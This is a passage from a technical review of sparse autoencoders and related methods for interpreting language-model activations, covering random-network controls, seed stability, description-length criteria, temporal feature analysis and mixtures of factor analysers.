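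A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and used each label to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in a text. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

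One reply is that a random network still carries the structure of its input. If a token's vector is a sparse sum Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

This is the same sparse code z with different directions. An SAE could then describe a random network correctly, because the network's activations still reveal the input word. The control supports this reply, since the labels failed once the token vectors contained no information about the words.

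In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer MLP. The outputs were nearly as easy to encode sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian as when they were sparse, so some of the sparsity may come from the architecture rather than from the text or training.

In the trained networks, latents in later layers did respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. High average label scores are therefore poor evidence that SAEs have found learned concepts. A latent that responds to many words with related meanings is better evidence, because latents in the random networks mostly responded to particular tokens.

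### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the trained network but randomising part of the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B activations from 500 million tokens. In the first control, they fixed random dictionary directions and trained the encoder. In the second, they fixed random encoder directions and trained the decoder. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the dictionary directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

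With JumpReLU and an L0 of 160, the ordinary SAE had an FVE of 0.85 and the soft-frozen one 0.79. The SAE with a fixed random dictionary reached only 0.58, and the one with a fixed random encoder 0.60. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model predict from each latent's label which texts would activate it. For BatchTopK, the model's accuracy was 0.90 with the ordinary SAE and 0.88 with the soft-frozen one.

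The good results of the soft-frozen SAE do not show that random directions are enough, because training can still partly align each latent with a feature. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction r equals 0.8r + 0.6u, where u can be any unit vector perpendicular to r. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to r, so training can give each latent a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature.

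An SAE with a fixed random dictionary is a cleaner control, and it did as well as an ordinary SAE on one test. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated examples of a concept from other texts, and both SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. They attribute this to some of the tens of thousands of latents matching a concept by chance. Finding one latent that predicts a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated it. Reconstruction quality, however, does distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

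### SAEs trained from different seeds

An SAE's initial weights are set randomly from a seed. If SAEs recover the network's own features, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched latents in one SAE with latents in the other, and counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder directions and their dictionary directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

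Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared only 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with more latents overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss latents that people would find meaningful.

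In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and compared their dictionary directions to measure how often each latent reappeared. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens lowered the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off. Labels for unstable latents more often described fragments of spelling, while those for stable latents more often described phrases and broader meanings.

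The unstable latents had individual directions that did not match between SAEs, but together they covered much the same part of activation space, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the network uses a region with relatively few dimensions and that each SAE learns a different set of directions to describe it.

To show that this could happen, they made artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary feature directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Concepts that need several dimensions, such as the weekday circle, could cause the same instability in a real network.

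The evidence from GPT-2 itself is weaker. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the whole space, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. That is lower than the 80% for stable latents, but far more than the two dimensions of a plane, and it does not identify any particular concept. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explanation covers every unstable latent.

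In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary were more stable in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They had expected these latents to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves more choice of directions. A latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours predicted its stability with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of tokens on which it was active scored 0.61.

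Stable latents also usually responded to the same inputs as their matches in other SAEs. At k = 64 and k = 128, a stable latent's activity had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens with that of its match, but almost no correlation with that of the second-best match. The share of latents that were stable depended heavily on k, the number of active latents. It was 64% at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. The activations had only 512 dimensions, so the code at k = 256 was hardly sparse, and most of its latents were rarely active.

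Unlike label scores, stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high label scores. If stable latents came only from the SAE's loss, they should have appeared with the random network too.

A stable latent may not match a feature of the network, because a bias in the loss can produce the same distortion from every seed. With an L1 penalty instead of TopK, up to 81% of the latents were stable and less than 1% were unstable, though reconstruction was worse. But the L1 penalty also encourages absorption, so a "starts with S" latent could fail to activate on "snake" in all 96 SAEs.

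### Whether the network uses these directions

Testing premise 5 requires evidence about what the network does with a direction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. Removing stable latents damaged its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which they used because unstable latents are active less often. The latents that recur across seeds therefore also carry most of the information needed for GPT-2's predictions.

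This does not prove that GPT-2 computes with those particular directions, because a latent can have the expected effect if its direction only overlaps with one that the network uses. In the snake example, the network's direction for "snake" is (0, 1). Steering along (0.71, 0.71) would increase the "snake" component, so the output would probably fit the label, but it would also increase "starts with S".

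Korznikov and colleagues tested how far such overlap can go by comparing an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with a control whose dictionary was random and fixed. With each SAE, they copied selected latents from one city to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to see whether Gemma would place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving other facts. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher L0 values, and the control scored 0.57 to 0.62.

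By that formula, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, so the random dictionary did only a little better than no edit. The soft-frozen SAE matched or beat the ordinary one, reaching 0.78. Learned directions therefore help with editing, but they need not be very close to the ones ordinary training finds.

### Whether the code has to be unique

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that latents are the basic units of a network's representations. Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it as showing that latents change with dictionary size and that researchers can merge latents from different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose add that a second SAE can split the first SAE's latents into more specific ones. There is then no obvious reason to treat either a large or a small dictionary as the right one.

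Paulo and Belrose respond by giving up the claim that an SAE finds a unique set of features. They regard an SAE as a useful way to divide activation space, which other SAEs may divide differently. Similarly, a map that divides a country by province and one that divides it by river basin can be equally accurate. On this view, differences between seeds do not count against SAEs, but leaving out what the network needs from a reconstruction still would.

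The view is enough for a researcher who wants to steer a model with a latent that works, but not for one who wants a complete list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that such a list could help show that a model will never lie. If one SAE has no latent for deception, another SAE might have one, or more specific latents might have absorbed the deception feature.

Combining several SAEs gives a more repeatable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from SAEs trained with many different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Pooling reduces the influence of the seed, but it cannot restore a feature if the training loss causes every SAE to split or absorb it.

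## Description length as the measure of a good explanation

An SAE's loss penalizes the latents that are active on each input but not the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't discourage giving every activation its own latent. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the best explanation is the one that requires the fewest bits to transmit the data, including the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

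### A sender and a receiver

Imagine a sender who has a large collection of activations and a receiver who has to rebuild them. If they use an SAE, the sender transmits the dictionary once. For each activation, the sender then transmits the code, meaning which latents are active and how strongly, and the residual, which is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The residual only has to be as precise as the receiver requires. For N activations, the average cost is:

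bits per activation = code + residual + dictionary/N

An SAE could have one latent for each of a billion GPT-2 activations. Each activation's code would then take only 30 bits, enough to pick one entry out of a billion, and there would be no residual. But each activation has 768 numbers, so at eight bits per number, each dictionary entry would take 6,144 bits and be used for only one activation. The total would be 6,174 bits per activation, slightly more than sending the activation itself. An ordinary dictionary of 25,000 directions takes about 154 million bits, or about 0.15 bits per activation when spread over the billion.

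### Sparsity as a special case

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, October 2024) proposed judging SAEs by description length, and later papers on SAEs trace the idea to it. It credits earlier work by Ramirez and Sapiro, who used minimum description length to choose dictionaries for sparse coding in 2012, and by researchers at Anthropic, who found in 2023 that, on artificial data, the entropy of an SAE's code "bounces" when the dictionary has the right number of features.

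For a dictionary of D latents, with L0 of them active and B bits for each strength, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper limit on the length of the code:

bits ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to name one latent. If D and B are fixed, the shortest code is the one with the fewest active latents, so sparsity is a special case of short description. If the dictionary can grow, the sparsest code may not be the shortest, because naming each latent takes more bits in a larger dictionary.

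The paper compares three ways of sending a GPT-2 activation. An open-source SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits, using 7 bits for each active latent's strength. Sending the 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The third way uses a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this, but it multiplies the two terms in the formula instead of adding them. The correct total is 2,006 bits, with 7 for the strength and 1,999 to identify the entry. The SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin.

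The comparison also favours the SAE because it reconstructs only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact. If the missing 7% were Gaussian noise spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, reducing it to 1% would take about 1,080 more bits (768 × ½ log₂ 7), though a residual with more structure would take fewer.

Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error, measured either on the activations or on the model's next-token predictions, and look for the shortest code that stays within it. They don't count the bits needed to encode the residual. They also leave out the bits for the dictionary, since the number per activation shrinks as the data grows. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size but not for one that gains an entry with every new activation.

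### When the sparser code is longer

Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the same activations equally well. One has 16,384 latents and uses 32 at a time, and the other has 1,048,576 and uses 24. The sender uses 8 bits to encode the strength of each active latent, and must also specify which k of the D latents are active. There are C(D, k) possible sets, so specifying one takes log₂ C(D, k) bits if every set is treated as equally likely.

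| | 16,384 latents, 32 active | 1,048,576 latents, 24 active |
|---|---|---|
| Which latents are active | 330 bits | 401 bits |
| Their strengths | 256 bits | 192 bits |
| Total | 586 bits | 593 bits |

The second SAE uses a quarter fewer latents, but its code is longer because each latent takes more bits to identify in a dictionary 64 times as large.

The difference is small and depends on how the sender identifies the active latents. The formula from Ayonrinde and colleagues gives 704 bits for the first SAE and 672 for the second, which reverses the ranking. In this formula, each active latent is encoded separately, so the total includes bits for the order in which the sender lists them. The receiver doesn't need that order, which accounts for 118 bits of the first total and 79 of the second.

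The totals also leave out three things:

- **The dictionary.** For 768-dimensional activations at 8 bits per number, it adds 0.1 bits per activation to the first total and 6.4 to the second if there are a billion activations. With 100 million activations, it adds 1 and 64.
- **The residual.** The example assumes that it costs the same for both SAEs. If it were Gaussian noise in all 768 dimensions, a reduction of little more than 1% in the second SAE's squared error would make up the difference.
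- **Unequal frequencies.** A better code would give common latents shorter names. A latent active on one token in 16 needs a name of about 4 bits, while one active on one token in 65,536 needs 16. Dead latents would cost nothing to leave out of the code.

These omissions could change which SAE has the shorter description, so L0 and dictionary size are not enough to determine which one does.

### Handwritten digits

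Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values, and compared those with the same squared error, about 0.015. They then rounded the strengths as coarsely as they could without increasing the error much, which left about 5 bits for each nonzero strength. Then they computed the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would need per value, and added up these entropies.

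Narrow dictionaries with many active latents had long codes because the code had to include a strength for each active latent. Their latents were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns covering much of the image. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents also had long codes, because identifying each active latent took more bits. Their latents looked like whole digits copied from the training set. The dictionary with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

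The experiment shows that description length can pick out a sensible dictionary size where sparsity alone would favour memorised digits. The result is appealing because people would also describe a digit by its strokes, but the judgement that strokes are the meaningful parts came from looking at the latents. The SAEs also encoded images rather than a network's activations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shortest code for a language model's activations would be equally easy to read.

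### Splitting and hierarchy

Feature splitting was another reason for the proposal. Take two properties, A and B, each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents that never occur together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0. Its description length depends on how often A and B occur together, as this calculation shows for a code that treats each latent independently and ignores strengths:

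| Inputs with both A and B | Latents for A and B | Three exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.938 bits, L0 = 0.20 | 0.954 bits, L0 = 0.19 |
| 8% | 0.938 bits, L0 = 0.20 | 0.685 bits, L0 = 0.12 |

Keeping A and B as two latents gives the shorter description when they are independent, but giving the combination its own latent is shorter when they nearly always occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore see description length as a way to decide when splitting is worthwhile, whereas minimising L0 always favours splitting.

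Hierarchical features are harder to handle. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and 2% mention a bird. If the code treats latents as independent, an SAE with latents for "bird" and "other animal" needs 0.544 bits per input, while one with latents for "animal" and "bird" needs 0.610. Merely replacing the L1 penalty with this description length would therefore still encourage absorption.

As a remedy, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose arranging the latents in a tree and sending "bird" only when "animal" is active. This takes 0.541 bits, and they show that such a code is always shorter than the one with exclusive latents. The saving is only 0.003 bits in this example, but it grows when both properties are common. The receiver must also know the tree in advance, or the sender must use extra bits to describe it.

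### Counting blocks, features and dictionary entries

Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose among SAEs after training. Later work has used related counts to compare other kinds of dictionaries, measure superposition, and change the training loss.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) counts the three parts of the description length most fully. It replaces single directions with blocks of directions that are active together. A block can hold a circle, such as the one for days of the week, so the sender can specify a point on it with only one name and two strengths. On activations from DINOv3, an image model, the block dictionaries gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, for a fixed amount of error. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. This supports the idea, which Engels and colleagues proposed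 for language models, that features often occupy a few dimensions, although the evidence here comes from images.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (Zhao, Tang and Li, 2026) adds a storage penalty to the loss, alongside the squared error and the L1 penalty. The storage penalty is based on the sum of the greatest strength each dictionary direction reaches on any input. A direction that is never active adds nothing to this sum, and an active one adds the same amount whether it reaches its greatest strength on one input or thousands. Zhao and colleagues derive this loss from a probability model instead of a bit count, but the two are closely related because the negative logarithm of a probability is a code length.

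On small patches of CIFAR-100 photographs, their method used 19 of 128 available directions and had a root-mean-square error of 0.099. A JumpReLU SAE used 61 directions and had an error of 0.104. The errors varied enough between training runs that the smaller dictionary is a clearer improvement than the lower error. Their method took 44 seconds to train, compared with 3 for the SAE. Language-model activations are very different from 64-pixel patches and may need far more directions.

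Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use entropy to measure how many features a network has squeezed into its neurons. They train an SAE and compute pᵢ, the share of the total activation strength that belongs to latent i. The number of effective features is then:

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a 97% share and the others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the network has more effective features than neurons.

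The measure's values correlated at 0.94 with reference values that Bereska and colleagues computed from the weights of 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. In a further test, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the L1 penalty was strong enough. The count kept growing under a weak penalty because the SAE kept splitting features, and the features disappeared under a very strong one.

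Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings instead of reading F as a literal number of features. In one such comparison, they trained image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. If superposition made networks vulnerable to these inputs, the training should have reduced F. F fell in small networks with hard tasks but rose in large networks with easy tasks.

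They also acknowledge that the measure assumes features are linear and contribute independently. If an SAE divides a circle evenly among 50 latents, F is 50, or 25 features for each of the circle's two dimensions, even though the network stores a single variable.

### Activations, parameters and computation

A short description of activations may reveal little about how the network produced them. The ten latents for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku describe the count well, but they leave out the attention head that compares it with the width of the line.

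Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the network's weights instead. They build on *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which looked for the smallest set of parameter components that could reproduce a network's output on each input. The newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple matrices:

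W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activation points along v and outputs u scaled by that amount. A separate network predicts which subcomponents matter for each token. Training aims to keep the number that matter small while ensuring that the others can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. An adversarial procedure searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

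VPD also penalises subcomponents that are needed often. The penalty for one subcomponent needed on half of all tokens is slightly larger than the total penalty for two needed on a quarter each, which favours putting unrelated functions in separate subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this penalty partly by description length. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more tokens, so the sender would have to specify that subcomponent more precisely.

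They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Specifying which 205 takes roughly 1,440 bits with a uniform code. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents that the separate network marked as important, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which it had first reached after 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents were not always safe to remove. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the resulting output and the original was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.

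Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this approach assumes less about representations than SAEs do, because every combination of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original network's weights. For example, it can find mechanisms that act on several dimensions at once. But it still assumes that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, which is a sparsity assumption about mechanisms instead of features.

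They also show why using few components per input is not enough for a good explanation. Suppose someone invents a separate set of weights for every input, chosen to give the correct output on that input alone. Each input then needs only one component, but the result is a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. VPD's removal test excludes it, because adding the components invented for other inputs would change the output.

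Bushnaq and colleagues call even the parameters used on an input "merely a proxy measure" for the computation. Two inputs might need the same number of subcomponents, but one input's subcomponents might act separately while the other's interact through many neurons. The second computation would be much harder to explain. The researchers have no general measure of how simple a computation is, and regard finding one as an open problem.

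### Short codes that explain nothing

The length of a description depends on what the receiver already has. If the receiver has a copy of GPT-2, the sender can simply transmit the text. Each new token takes at most 15.6 bits, since GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens to choose from, and the receiver can run the model to compute every activation exactly. This is about 90 times shorter than the SAE's 1,405 bits, with no residual, yet it explains nothing about what the activations represent. (Natural language autoencoders also use text as a code, but the text is a description of the activation instead of the model's input.)

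The same dependence affects the choice between dictionaries. In the example where A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, splitting saved 0.25 bits because the code treated the latents as independent. If the receiver knows how often each combination occurs, the best code takes 0.68 bits with either dictionary, so description length gives no reason to split. The apparent evidence about the features came partly from the receiver not knowing these frequencies.

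Two codes can also have the same length when only one of them is readable. Suppose half of all texts are in French, half are legal, and the two properties are independent. One code gives yes-or-no answers to "French" and "legal". Another gives them to "French" and "exactly one of the two is true". Both take two bits and allow the receiver to recover both properties, but the second answer in the second code means little without the first. When the properties are sparse, the readable code can be shorter. If each property were true of only 10% of texts, coding the answers separately would take 0.94 bits per text on average with the first code and 1.15 with the second.

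Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that length alone does not make an explanation understandable, so they add a requirement they call independent additivity. The explanation of several active latents together must approximately equal the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, a reader would have to learn how the latents interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs. A linear decoder meets the requirement in the sense that each latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction. A tree also meets it if people read each branch as a unit.

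The requirement that people can understand each part of an explanation separately rules out the code with "exactly one of the two is true", but it is also a structural assumption. It replaces the assumption that activations are sparse with one about what makes an explanation good. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the requirement to the explanation, not to the network, which may combine its features in ways that no such explanation can describe briefly.

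Other researchers treat brevity as only one property of a good explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures conciseness by the bits needed for the latents and counts it as one of several explanatory virtues. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) measures code size by the number of active latents and treats polysemanticity separately from code size and error. An SAE with a short, accurate code may therefore still have latents that mix several concepts.

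Description length also doesn't measure how important a feature is to people. A dictionary direction of 768 eight-bit numbers takes 6,144 bits to store. If it saves 20 bits on each token where it is active, it has to be active on at least 308 tokens in the data to shorten the total description. A direction for a common formatting quirk would easily reach that number, while one for deception might not if the data contained few examples of it.

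## Assumptions other than sparse directions: regions, time and roles

Description length can help choose between dictionaries, but someone first has to decide what a dictionary contains and how its entries combine. We can write an SAE's assumptions about this as a generative model, a procedure that would produce activations if those assumptions were true. For each token, the model picks a few latents at random, gives each one a strength, adds up their directions and adds a little noise. Other generative models start from what earlier tokens contained, from a set of small regions in activation space, or from words paired with their positions in a sentence.

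### The SAE loss as a claim about time

The SAE's recipe says nothing about the order of the tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show how this follows from the loss. For a text of T tokens, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

loss = Σₜ (‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ|zₜ|)

Here |zₜ| stands for the sum of the strengths in the code for token t. Adding terms in a loss corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so

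exp(−loss) = Πₜ exp(−‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖²) × exp(−λ|zₜ|)

Up to a constant, the first factor is the probability of the activation if it equals Dzₜ plus Gaussian noise. The second is the prior, the probability of the code before the activation is known. The codes with the lowest loss are therefore the most probable codes given the activation and this prior.

The prior for the whole text is a product of identical factors, one per token. Under this prior, the codes of different tokens are independent, and the number of active latents follows the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. If two latents could reconstruct the French part of an activation equally well, using one of them for a whole French paragraph would have the same loss as switching between them at every word.

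Codes can be correlated even under an independent prior, because the encoder will usually give similar codes to neighbouring activations that are similar. The prior matters most when several codes fit the activation about equally well, which is common when a dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions.

Lubana and colleagues also prove that an accurate SAE with too few active latents must break up a curved surface. If the number of active latents is no larger than the surface's dimension at some point, the SAE has to use different codes for points near that point. The circle that an SAE divides among 50 latents is a simple case.

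### How activations change through a text

To compare the prior with real activations, Lubana and colleagues projected each activation in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B onto the space spanned by the activations before it. The activations of 500 earlier tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly across Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random 500-dimensional subspace would explain about 22%. It is not spread evenly, so some of the 80% may come from directions that vary a lot in any text. The similarity between an activation and earlier ones also depended on its position in the text, so the statistics of the activations change over the course of a text.

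Their evidence against constant sparsity is weaker. They took activations at the same position in many texts and estimated how many directions the activations spread over. The number rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens' activations within each text. They interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts per activation, but the measure describes variety across texts, not the number of concepts in one activation. If every activation had one active latent, chosen with equal probability from 100 perpendicular directions, the measure would be 100. The measure could therefore rise because texts diverge at later positions, even if L0 stayed at 1. The estimate also assumes that the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular.

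### Separating the predictable from the new

The alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, temporal feature analysis, has a different generative story. Each activation is a part that resembles its context plus a part that is new:

xₜ = D(pₜ + nₜ)

The algorithm first encodes all the tokens with a linear map and a ReLU. An attention step then combines the earlier tokens' codes, giving more weight to those most similar to the current token's code. The result is the predictable code pₜ. The method subtracts Dpₜ from the activation and encodes the remainder with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder, which gives the new code nₜ. Only nₜ has to be sparse. The code pₜ is not strictly predictable from the earlier tokens, because the attention step uses the current activation to decide which of them to draw on.

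After training on Gemma 2 2B activations from a billion tokens, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE, and the two were about level on stories and code. On web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's norm but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, while the new part explained 66%. This suggests that much of the predictable part changes little from one activation to the next.

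The two methods differ much more in what their codes contain. Lubana and colleagues separated the slow changes in Gemma's activations over a story from the fast ones, and measured how similar each was to the codes on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow changes and 0.18 for the fast ones, while the new code scored 0.19 and 0.75. TopK SAE codes scored 0.35 and 0.54. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, tokens from the same event had more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events, while SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word.

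Some of this smoothness comes from the method itself. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same context, so combinations of earlier tokens' codes will tend to be similar from one token to the next. A running average of SAE codes would also change slowly, so it would be a useful baseline.

Lubana and colleagues ran a more specific test with 50 sentences such as "The old man the boat", where a reader first takes "man" as a noun and has to revise this on reaching "the boat". They compared these with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the codes for the subject, verb and object changed sharply between versions with SAEs but hardly at all with the predictable code. They had expected the similarities to stay stable if a model keeps both readings open until it reaches the object.

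They also tested whether the predictable code affects Gemma's output. They assigned words to the nodes of a small graph and gave Gemma a long random walk between neighbouring words. With enough text, Gemma began to predict words that were neighbours in the graph, which it could only have learned from the prompt. A two-dimensional plot of the predictable codes showed the graph clearly. When they replaced the last word's position in this plot with another word's, Gemma's predictions changed as the graph implied for 4 of the 9 words. The same edit with SAE codes worked for none. The success rate is modest, but unlike the smooth curves, this result links the predictable code to Gemma's output.

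The character count in fixed-width text would be a difficult case for this method. On the first line, the count rises with every token, so a weighted average of earlier counts is always too low. Unless the attention step learns to move the count forward, the new part has to correct it at every token. Those corrections would be related, but the method's prior treats the new parts of different tokens as independent. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this independence is still an assumption.

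The division also suits some layers better than others. At a layer about 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers may discard context that isn't needed for the next prediction. If so, the standard SAE prior could fit those layers better.

### Activation space as a set of regions

A mixture of factor analysers, a statistical method from 1996, assumes that activations gather in many regions and vary in only a few directions within each. To produce an activation, choose region k with probability πₖ, start at its centre μₖ, move a random distance along each of its R directions, and add noise:

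x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The columns of Wₖ are the region's directions, and the entries of z are independent draws from a standard bell curve. Every region is then a stretched Gaussian cloud, and the density of activations at x is the weighted sum of the clouds:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

N(x | μ, C) is the Gaussian density with centre μ and covariance C, which describes the density's width in each direction. Ψ gives the noise variance for each coordinate and is the same for all regions.

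A two-dimensional example shows how the method assigns an activation to a region. Region A is centred at (0, 0) with direction (2, 0), and region B is centred at (3, 0) with direction (0, 2). The regions are equally common, and each has a noise variance of 0.25 in each coordinate. The point (2, 0) is closer to B's centre, but A is wide horizontally and B is narrow. The density of A at this point is about 4.6 times that of B, so the point belongs to A with probability 0.82. Within A, the best estimate of z is 0.94, which reconstructs the point as (1.88, 0).

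Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained such mixtures on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 million activations for each mixture. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They placed the initial centres by clustering, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make the activations as probable as possible. The largest mixtures contain 352,000 vectors, counting centres and directions, but describing one activation requires only the name of a region, about 15 bits, and ten coordinates.

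Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one for film and fiction genres. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. A mixture can therefore split a concept across several regions, much as an SAE can split one across several latents.

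With 32,000 regions, the mixture had a lower squared error than a public SAE at two of the four layers tested and a higher one at the other two. (The paper's text states that the SAEs had lower error in every setting, but its own table contradicts this.)

### Finding and changing variables with regions

Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether a method can locate a variable in a model's activations. The four variables are a city's continent, country and language, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For each variable, a supervised procedure picks the most useful parts of the decomposition, and the score measures whether editing only those parts changes the model's answer as it should.

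| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
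| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE in all eight cases. DAS, which learns a subspace for each variable from labelled examples, beat the mixture in six. But the comparison with SAEs is uneven. Shafran and colleagues trained the mixtures on activations from the benchmark's own training examples, with only 25 to 250 regions, and reported the best of several settings. They took the SAE scores from the earlier paper that introduced the benchmark.

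It is also unclear how much the regions contributed. On the three city variables, a single factor analyser for the whole space matched the mixture. On answer position it scored far lower than the mixture, with 35.0 against 80.2 in Gemma and 34.8 against 70.5 in Llama. Shafran and colleagues conclude that this more complex task needs local structure, but PCA, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, scored 77.9 in Gemma and 74.3 in Llama. The single analyser may have had too few directions, since it had only as many as one region of the mixture.

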